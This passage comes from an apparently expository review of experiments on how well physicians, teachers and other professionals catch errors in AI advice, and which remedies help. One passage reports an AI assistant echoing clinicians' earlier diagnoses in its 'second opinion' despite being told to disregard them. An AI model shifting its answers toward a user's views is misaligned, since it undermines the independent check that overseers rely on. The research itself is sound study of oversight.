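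Testing whether the AI label adds to the harm would require a third group that reads the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under a senior colleague's name. If this group's scores fell just as far, the problem would be the wrong information, but if they fell less, some of the harm would come from how people treat machines. A fourth group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The trial would also need many more people. With 22 physicians per group, Qazi and colleagues could estimate their 14-point difference only to within about six points, so they would probably have missed a label effect of three or four points.

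For a hospital that relies on physicians to catch errors, a missed error is equally serious whatever its psychological cause. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If physicians give advice extra credit because it comes from a machine, teaching them not to may help. If any plausible wrong statement misleads them, they need independent evidence to check it against, and the hospital should compare the AI with human advisers, who also make mistakes.

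### What the missing groups might have shown

Older trials, from before physicians had conversational assistants, fill some of these gaps. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac summarises, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers measured the clinicians' unaided accuracy, then showed them predictions from an AI model with a deliberate, systematic bias. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it. Bad advice can therefore be worse than no advice, at least when it is a prediction shown on a screen.

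Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

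Neither study had a group that received the same errors from a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Do as AI say*, which gave physicians X-ray advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the advice did not come from a language model and the physicians could not question it.

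A much larger experiment with teachers found that the label sometimes matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair grade in seconds. For half the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether the proposed grade was said to come from "a colleague" or "an algorithmic grading system". Each teacher then gave their own grade.

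| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, human label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had given the grade. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers (p = 0.003). The raw averages in the table differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, labeling it as an AI's made no significant difference.

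Both effects are small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The proposed grade was always three points off, and teachers still ended between 1.4 and 1.9 points away from the fair grade on average, even though they could see the answer. Some of this may have been deliberate. Several teachers wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life into account, so a teacher who gives a struggling pupil 4 instead of 2 may not have missed anything. But kindness would not explain why teachers also left grades too low when the proposed grade was too harsh.

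Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had given their own grade, and they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with special respect for a strict AI. The finding that younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers deferred most is also uncertain, because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

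The experiment is still useful because it shows that a reviewer can catch some errors better than others. A school that tested its teachers only with inflated grades would conclude that the AI label did no harm. Likewise, the pump analyst might question an assistant that rates a supplier as safe but accept one that rates it as risky, because caution sounds responsible. A good supplier wrongly rated as risky would then lose the contract, and probably nobody would find out.

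Reviewers can also fail to respond to the quality of the advice at all. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw AI advice on sensitive decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

### When the outcomes contradict the AI

The physicians in Qazi's trial never learned whether their diagnoses were right. At work, people sometimes find out, and might then stop trusting a system that keeps failing. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

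The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned straight away whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

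| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false label would have harmed patients. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the patients with the favourable label would recover, but only 48% of the others, who would have responded to the drug just as well. The physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability did not measurably affect how often they gave the drug, so a hospital could not have identified the careful physicians by asking who trusted the system.

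The evidence against the labels was less obvious than it sounds, however. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time by chance, if each recovery was independent. A physician who began by believing the AI could reasonably have still partly believed it at the end of the session. But chance differences would not consistently favour either label, so they cannot explain why the physicians as a group tended towards the AI's view.

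The participants' belief in the useless drug probably has little to do with AI. For patients with the favourable label, they rated it 68, almost the same as the drug that worked, and both ratings are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. They seem to have noticed how many treated patients recovered but overlooked how many untreated patients did too, a mistake people also make about folk remedies.

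Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too, since no group saw the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users, in which they did not explicitly describe the classification as coming from an AI, so a confident label may be enough to produce the effect, whatever its source. The task was also very different from a consultation, because participants had no medical history, no dialogue and no way to ask how the AI had sorted the patients.

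### Average benefit

Most trials that don't alter the AI's advice find some benefit or no clear difference, so these results don't mean that professionals do worse with AI.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomised trials, run in late 2023, in which physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked with either a language model or conventional resources alone. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that the model could produce an answer that users from the general public did not end up with. A later trial by Goh's group, in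 which physicians received information about a patient in stages, found a modest improvement in decisions about care.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled medical trials published up to June 2025, only ten of which met its criteria. Clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and management, but that figure comes from two studies. A new study's result would probably fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always beat it. For oversight, that comparison matters more than the one with unaided clinicians, because it shows whether the clinician's review improves the result.

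In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons across 106 experiments, most of which did not involve generative AI. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone.

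When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
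| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Out of 100 bird pictures, the AI got 27 wrong, and people who checked its answers reduced that to 10. Out of 100 hotel reviews, they increased the errors from 27 to 31, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The results probably differ because people who know a subject can also tell when to trust their own judgement. The pump analyst's checks should therefore help if the analyst knows more about pumps than the assistant does, which becomes less likely as assistants improve.

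*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis that covers generative AI, reaches the same conclusion. The researchers used AI agents to find and read the studies, which totaled 420 papers by late October, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The studies measured very different things, including speed and creative quality, so neither figure estimates how many errors people catch.

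The 2024 analysis found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Both found some sign that people and AI do better when each handles a different part of the task. But the 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, and its result could easily be due to chance. All these comparisons are between studies that also differ in many other ways.

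*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers behind that result included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. In studies that gave explanations without such feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In studies that gave both, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

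This result is more encouraging than the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians had immediate feedback and still did not unlearn the labels. The two results are compatible because those physicians had no explanation to test against the outcomes, and their own decisions limited what they saw. A physician who withholds a drug never learns what it would have done, and an analyst who recommends one pump rarely learns how the other would have performed. Berger and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, and none of the 74 papers had randomised whether people received feedback.

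### Why scores can rise while errors get through

A trial can show both that an assistant raises the average score and that people are bad at catching its errors. Suppose physicians working alone get the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, and the assistant gives wrong advice in 10% of cases. Physicians using the assistant are right in 90% of the cases where its advice is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, or 85% of cases overall.

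| Right diagnoses | Physician alone | Physician with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cases with right advice | 63 | 81 | 90 |
| 10 cases with wrong advice | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| All 100 cases | 70 | 85 | 90 |

With the assistant, the physicians gain 18 right diagnoses and lose three, so their average rises by 15 points. They still do worse than the assistant alone, because they reject nine of its right diagnoses and correct only four of its ten wrong ones. The same pattern appears in both syntheses by Vaccaro and colleagues.

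A trial's result therefore depends heavily on how many errors the researchers include. If they planted errors in half of the cases, as Qazi and colleagues did for one group, the same physicians would get 65 out of 100 right, fewer than they would alone. With these numbers, physicians using the assistant do better than either would alone when the assistant is wrong between 20% and 40% of the time. Below 20%, the physicians still benefit from the assistant, but their review makes its results worse. Above 40%, they improve on its results but would do better without it.

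Cusacovich and colleagues found signs in a single trial that an AI assistant can both help and mislead doctors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in about half of the consultations they used an assistant that listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

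In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background and the doctors could not see its suggestions. Their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have happened anyway, because the same misleading symptoms led both the doctor and the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis. The remaining 17 percentage points are the best estimate of the assistant's influence, but with so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

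The table above is based on the assumption that physicians working alone do as well on the cases the assistant gets wrong as on the rest. If hard cases tend to be hard for both, the physicians would get fewer than seven of those ten right on their own, and the assistant would have led them into fewer errors than it appears. In that case, a reviewer who ignored the assistant and worked through every case from scratch would still miss many of its errors.

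## Trials of ways to make people check

Employers and software designers can raise a reviewer's catch rate by changing either what the reviewer must do before accepting an answer or what the assistant shows. Both changes can also make people reject good advice, so a fair test must measure the false override rate as well as the catch rate. Few trials report the two separately.

### Making people think before they accept advice

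Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Cognitive forcing means using designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. It comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve this purpose. The idea is that people rarely weigh each AI recommendation and instead act on a general impression of how good the AI is, so an explanation does little unless something makes them read it.

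In the experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI got the highest-carbohydrate ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

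When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. They copied the AI's mistake 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the other group. But people who worked without AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

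Across all meals, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). Those averages imply that people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%). With an AI that errs a quarter of the time, this loss roughly cancels the gain from catching more of its errors. If the AI erred only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would fix about one more error in every 100 meals but lose about five right answers. The five-point loss is a rough inference from rounded averages, but at that error rate even a two-point loss would outweigh the gain.

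Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their result is not specific to the design in which people answered first. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong.

### Answering first while an AI fails

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested having people answer first, with no other measure added. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made its advice worse as the study went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with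 a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half the physicians saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others gave their own verdict first and could then revise it, which did not improve their results overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first.

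The two groups' results followed significantly different paths over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but that 13-point gap in one block could be chance (p ≈ 0.09 by a simple comparison), because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. The data are compatible with anything from a 27-point loss to a two-point gain, so they are stronger evidence against a large benefit than for real harm.

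Physicians who answered first did not become less accurate in their first answers as the AI failed, but they became less confident in them. Many apparently had the right answer and gave it up. The same thing happened in Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, where 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes. All of them answered first, and when the AI then gave a wrong answer, they abandoned 94 of their 203 right initial answers.

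Someone who believes an AI's stated accuracy can reasonably give up a right answer. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone may trust that the AI is right 96% of the time. By those figures, if the two make mistakes independently, the odds are six to one that the physician is wrong when they disagree. Answering before seeing the AI's answer reveals the disagreement but gives the physician no new evidence about who is right.

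Participants could have noticed that the AI had become less reliable from how often they disagreed with it. That physician should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 22% of recordings, and with one that is always wrong on 80%. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and only 18 did when asked about changes in the system. Recording first answers might help the hospital more than the physician, because the hospital could then count disagreements automatically. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better able to spot a malfunction than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

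### AI as first or second opinion

Unlike those two experiments, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) let people discuss the advice. The trial gave 70 US clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group worked out their own answers with conventional resources, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then revised them. The system could show the two opinions side by side, with criticism of each diagnosis, and clinicians could then question it freely.

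| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI | 75% | |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Clinicians clearly did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw it first or second. The differences between the two orders in overall score and time could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second (p = 0.026).

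The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not test which order helps people catch more of them. One clinician did catch a mistake while conversing with the model. The model's output said that a patient had a fever, the clinician objected that the case did not mention one, and the model's reply accepted that 99.6°F was too low to count. But many clinicians did not use the dialogue. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 never wrote anything beyond the required input, compared with three of 27 in the first-opinion group.

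The trial also showed that when clinicians answer first, the AI may repeat part of their answer in its second opinion, a drawback that fixed advice cannot have. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had seen them beforehand, and in 3% where it had not. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard them. The pump analyst could avoid this problem by writing down a choice privately, then giving the assistant only the tender documents.

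### Questions about plans and drafts

Assistants often write text rather than give a verdict. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's drafts for writing tasks, along with the plan it had followed. Before reading a draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

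The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Adding the "what if" questions didn't help further and may have done harm, although users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. The assumption questions may have worked better because people can check an assumption against the task, whereas guessing what a different plan would have produced doesn't test the current draft. For example, if the assistant's plan assumes that a hospital will keep its pumps for five years, an analyst can look up how long the hospital usually keeps them.

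In Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 34 people used a language model to write answers to personnel questions from a company document. The forcing designs, called "Read First", "Highlighting" and "Formulate", improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage when the model made things up. Some people added the model's text to their own correct answer even when the two conflicted, so the customer would have received both. This error can't occur in yes-or-no tasks, where people must either accept or reject the advice.

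In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy did not improve when the AI asked people questions or when people were asked to enter how confident they were. However, the experiment had only 18 people per design, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Warnings matched to the case

A warning about a specific answer can make checking it worth the cost, whereas a general warning doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and a warning light flags four of the wrong ones and ten correct ones. Of the 14 flagged recommendations, 29% are wrong. The analyst in the earlier example bears a tenth of a $10,000 loss and catches half of all errors, and each check costs $60. A check is worth $25 to the analyst without the light, but about $143 when the light flags the recommendation.

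Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder, participants had to be registered in Pakistan and have at least ten hours of training with language models.

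Half of the trial's design resembled that of the group's first trial, in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores. In the new part, the treatment group received two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

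This is the most promising result for professionals so far, but the score averages over cases with right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores in those cases rose by about 15 points. Some of the gain may have come from physicians following good advice more readily because of a favourable rating. The trial also tested the two cues only together, so the benchmark figure alone might have done little, or even made physicians defer more, as the stated 96% accuracy may have done in the heart-sound study.

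The traffic light prompts physicians to think, but it also passes on the judgement of three other AI models, so a physician could benefit simply by following it. The trial may also have overstated the light's benefit, because the errors were planted and the other models were not especially likely to make them. When ChatGPT gets a real case wrong, the other models may get it wrong too, and the light would then show the wrong answer as reliable. A trial using errors that models actually make would show how often this happens.

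### Doubt and confidence scores

An assistant can also warn people by sounding unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although few people would say that the two phrases mean different things.

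People's strong response to expressed doubt helps only if the assistant sounds unsure more often when it is wrong. If it expresses the same doubt about right and wrong answers, people will reject more of both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in earlier experiments, some expressions of uncertainty improved reliance and others did not. The speaker's perspective may matter, since the first-person "I'm not sure, but it seems" appears to lower agreement more than the impersonal "It's unclear, but it seems".

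Confidence scores have a mixed record. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure did no better than people who got only an explanation. Chen and colleagues found that showing confidence levels significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Only 18 people used their display, which also showed the person's own confidence and so may have made it easier to compare with the AI's. A score also helps only if it is well calibrated. The probabilities in the Wikipedia experiment were, but an assistant's own estimate of a pump's safety usually is not.

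### Sources and contradictions

Sources give the reviewer something to check. Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Each of its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers rejected | Average time when Theta was wrong |
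|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 22% | 33% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped people catch more errors without rejecting more right answers, but they took about half a minute longer. But assistants normally explain their answers, so the realistic gain from adding sources is closer to six percentage points (from 17% to 23%) than ten.

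Removing the explanation would not necessarily improve accuracy. If Theta were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, those given only sources would get about 29 of every 100 questions wrong, while those given both sources and an explanation would get 23 wrong. The group given both would miss slightly more of Theta's five errors but would answer wrongly on far fewer of the 95 questions Theta got right.

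Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The links were also real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources could make a wrong answer look better supported.

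Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. Participants could not send their questions because Theta gave only one fixed response, but the result suggests that a full first answer may discourage questions that could expose its mistakes.

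Some explanations contained a contradiction that revealed the error. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People corrected 30% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 17% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not assigned contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Software that highlights contradictions could still be useful, but it would miss wrong answers with consistent explanations.

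### Hearing both sides, and asking the user first

None of these trials tested two other plausible remedies. One is for the assistant to present the best case for each option before recommending one. In the farming experiment, most analysts chose whichever option they heard a case for, so hearing both cases should at least make the outcome depend less on the assistant's preference. This seems most useful where both options are defensible, as when the choice is between price and ease of use. Where one pump is unsafe, a skilful case for buying it could persuade an analyst who would otherwise have followed correct advice. Presenting both cases would also give the analyst twice as much to read.

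The assistant could instead ask what the user thinks before it answers. This would give the user an answer to defend, but the trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that the assistant might then shift its own answer towards the user's. It would be better for the assistant to settle its answer first and show it only after the user replies. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the assistant's answer and comparing users who must reply first with users who see it straight away.

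### Why the results conflict

| Remedy and task | Did people catch more errors? | Did they reject more correct advice? | Form of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three forcing designs, meals | Yes, 27% against 8% | Probably, by about five points | Fixed |
| Answering first, heart sounds | No | Unclear | Fixed |
| Answering first, diagnosis | Not tested | Not tested | Open dialogue |
| Questions about assumptions, writing | Probably, since over-reliance fell | Unclear | A plan and a draft |
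| Forcing designs, personnel answers | Not reliably | Unclear | Text to edit, turn by turn |
| Ratings from other models, diagnosis | Probably | Unclear | Fixed |
| Expressions of doubt | Probably | Probably, unless doubt tracks errors | Fixed |
| Confidence levels, diabetes meals | Unclear, but accuracy rose | Unclear | Fixed |
| Sources, factual questions | Yes, 32% against 22% | No | Fixed |
| Visible contradictions, factual questions | Yes, 30% against 17% | Not tested | Fixed |

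The results conflict partly because people in the two studies did not perform equally well without the remedy. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately caught only 8% of its errors, so almost anything that made them look at the photo could help. In the heart-sound study, physicians who saw the AI's advice first caught 65% of its errors in the last block. They were already listening to the recordings, so an extra step before the advice added little.

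The tasks also differed in how much extra effort could help. Looking at a meal again may reveal overlooked rice, but replaying an ambiguous heart sound gives a physician no new evidence. This would explain why showing people sources or other models' ratings, which adds evidence, worked fairly well, while having them answer first or asking them general questions had mixed results. However, the questions about assumptions worked without adding evidence, and the pattern rests on comparisons between very different experiments.

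These trials also gave people a high share of wrong advice, which favours any remedy that makes them more suspicious. The share was 25% in the meal experiment, 50% in the trials of sources and traffic lights, and 100% by the end of the heart-sound study. To find out whether a remedy would help its analysts, a hospital should measure their catch rate and false override rate on its own documents, then calculate the result using its assistant's actual error rate.

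## Workplace trials and surveys: output, quality and workload

Most workplace studies measure what companies already track, such as how many chats staff close and how long they take to finish documents. These studies show fairly well whether people get more done with AI, but much less about whether anyone checked the extra work. Companies rarely know how many of an assistant's errors their staff catch, because nobody plants errors in real work and real ones may take months to surface.

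### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support staff who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. An assistant built on a GPT model followed each chat and suggested replies, which staff could send, edit or ignore. With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't.

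The company introduced the assistant gradually and managers chose when each person got it, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared changes in the results of staff who had the assistant with changes among staff who did not yet have it. The 22 people who received it in an earlier randomised pilot showed similar gains.

On average, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed as staff worked faster. Both fell slightly among the most skilled staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the AI's suggestions may have distracted these workers, or tempted them to send a ready-made reply instead of thinking of a better one. Even so, the most skilled staff followed the suggestions more often over time.

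Staff followed 38% of suggestions on average. The researchers did not record which suggestions were wrong, so this figure cannot show whether those were the ones staff rejected.

A later trial at Alibaba came closer to measuring reliance. In early 2024, the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new support staff an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the chat by 1.1%, and customers gave slightly higher ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before, perhaps because company rules still limited what staff could offer.

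Ni and colleagues also compared the type of problem the assistant suggested with the type the staff member recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated staff used the assistant's suggestions in 40.4% of chats where the two types matched and 37.0% of chats where they did not. For the highest-rated staff, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. If a mismatch usually meant that the assistant was wrong, staff were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This measure is rough, because a staff member who believed the assistant's wrong diagnosis may have recorded it, which would count as a match.

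The assistant seemed to help weak staff and harm strong ones. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points out of five among the lowest-rated fifth of staff and fell by an estimated 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues think top staff with the assistant spent more time on their other open chats and kept each customer waiting.

These estimates look too large. The lowest-rated staff used the assistant in only 39% of chats, so a gain of 0.81 points implies that using it in every chat would add about two points on a five-point scale. People selected for extreme scores also tend to move back towards the average without help. Comparing them with equally low-rated staff who had no assistant should remove that effect, but this kind of explanation is hard to dismiss when the estimated gain is so large.

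### Email, documents and code

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of general office work. Microsoft, which employs three of the four researchers, worked with 66 large firms and 7,137 of their employees. Half of the employees received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings.

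Over six months, access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For people who became regular users because they had access, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They also seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but they spent as much time in meetings as before.

Microsoft's records covered people's activity in each program but not the content of their work, which makes the email result hard to interpret. Copilot can summarise long email threads, so some of the time saved was probably time people would have spent reading the messages. That is a real gain if the summary contains what they needed to know, but the records would show the same saving if it left out something important, such as a supplier's warning about a faulty part.

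Programming is a better place to look for checking because other developers usually review code before a project accepts it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

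The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Part of the explanation is that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. They also knew their projects far better than the AI did, so they had less to gain from its help and were better able to spot its mistakes. The trial did not measure what share of the AI's errors they caught, but their behaviour was much closer to what a board hopes for from its analyst than that of people who paste in AI output and submit it.

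The slowdown found in the first trial is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals range from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit developers willing to work without AI.

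### Faster, better written and wrong

Two experiments from 2023 shaped much of the early optimism about AI at work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and reports. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher.

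An early version of the paper also reported that 68% of the people with access to ChatGPT submitted its first output without editing it. That may have been sensible for these tasks, because the graders liked the result and the documents had few facts to get wrong. But much of the saving then came from skipping both the writing and the revision. A hospital could expect a similar saving on its tender reports only if nobody needed to read the tender documents.

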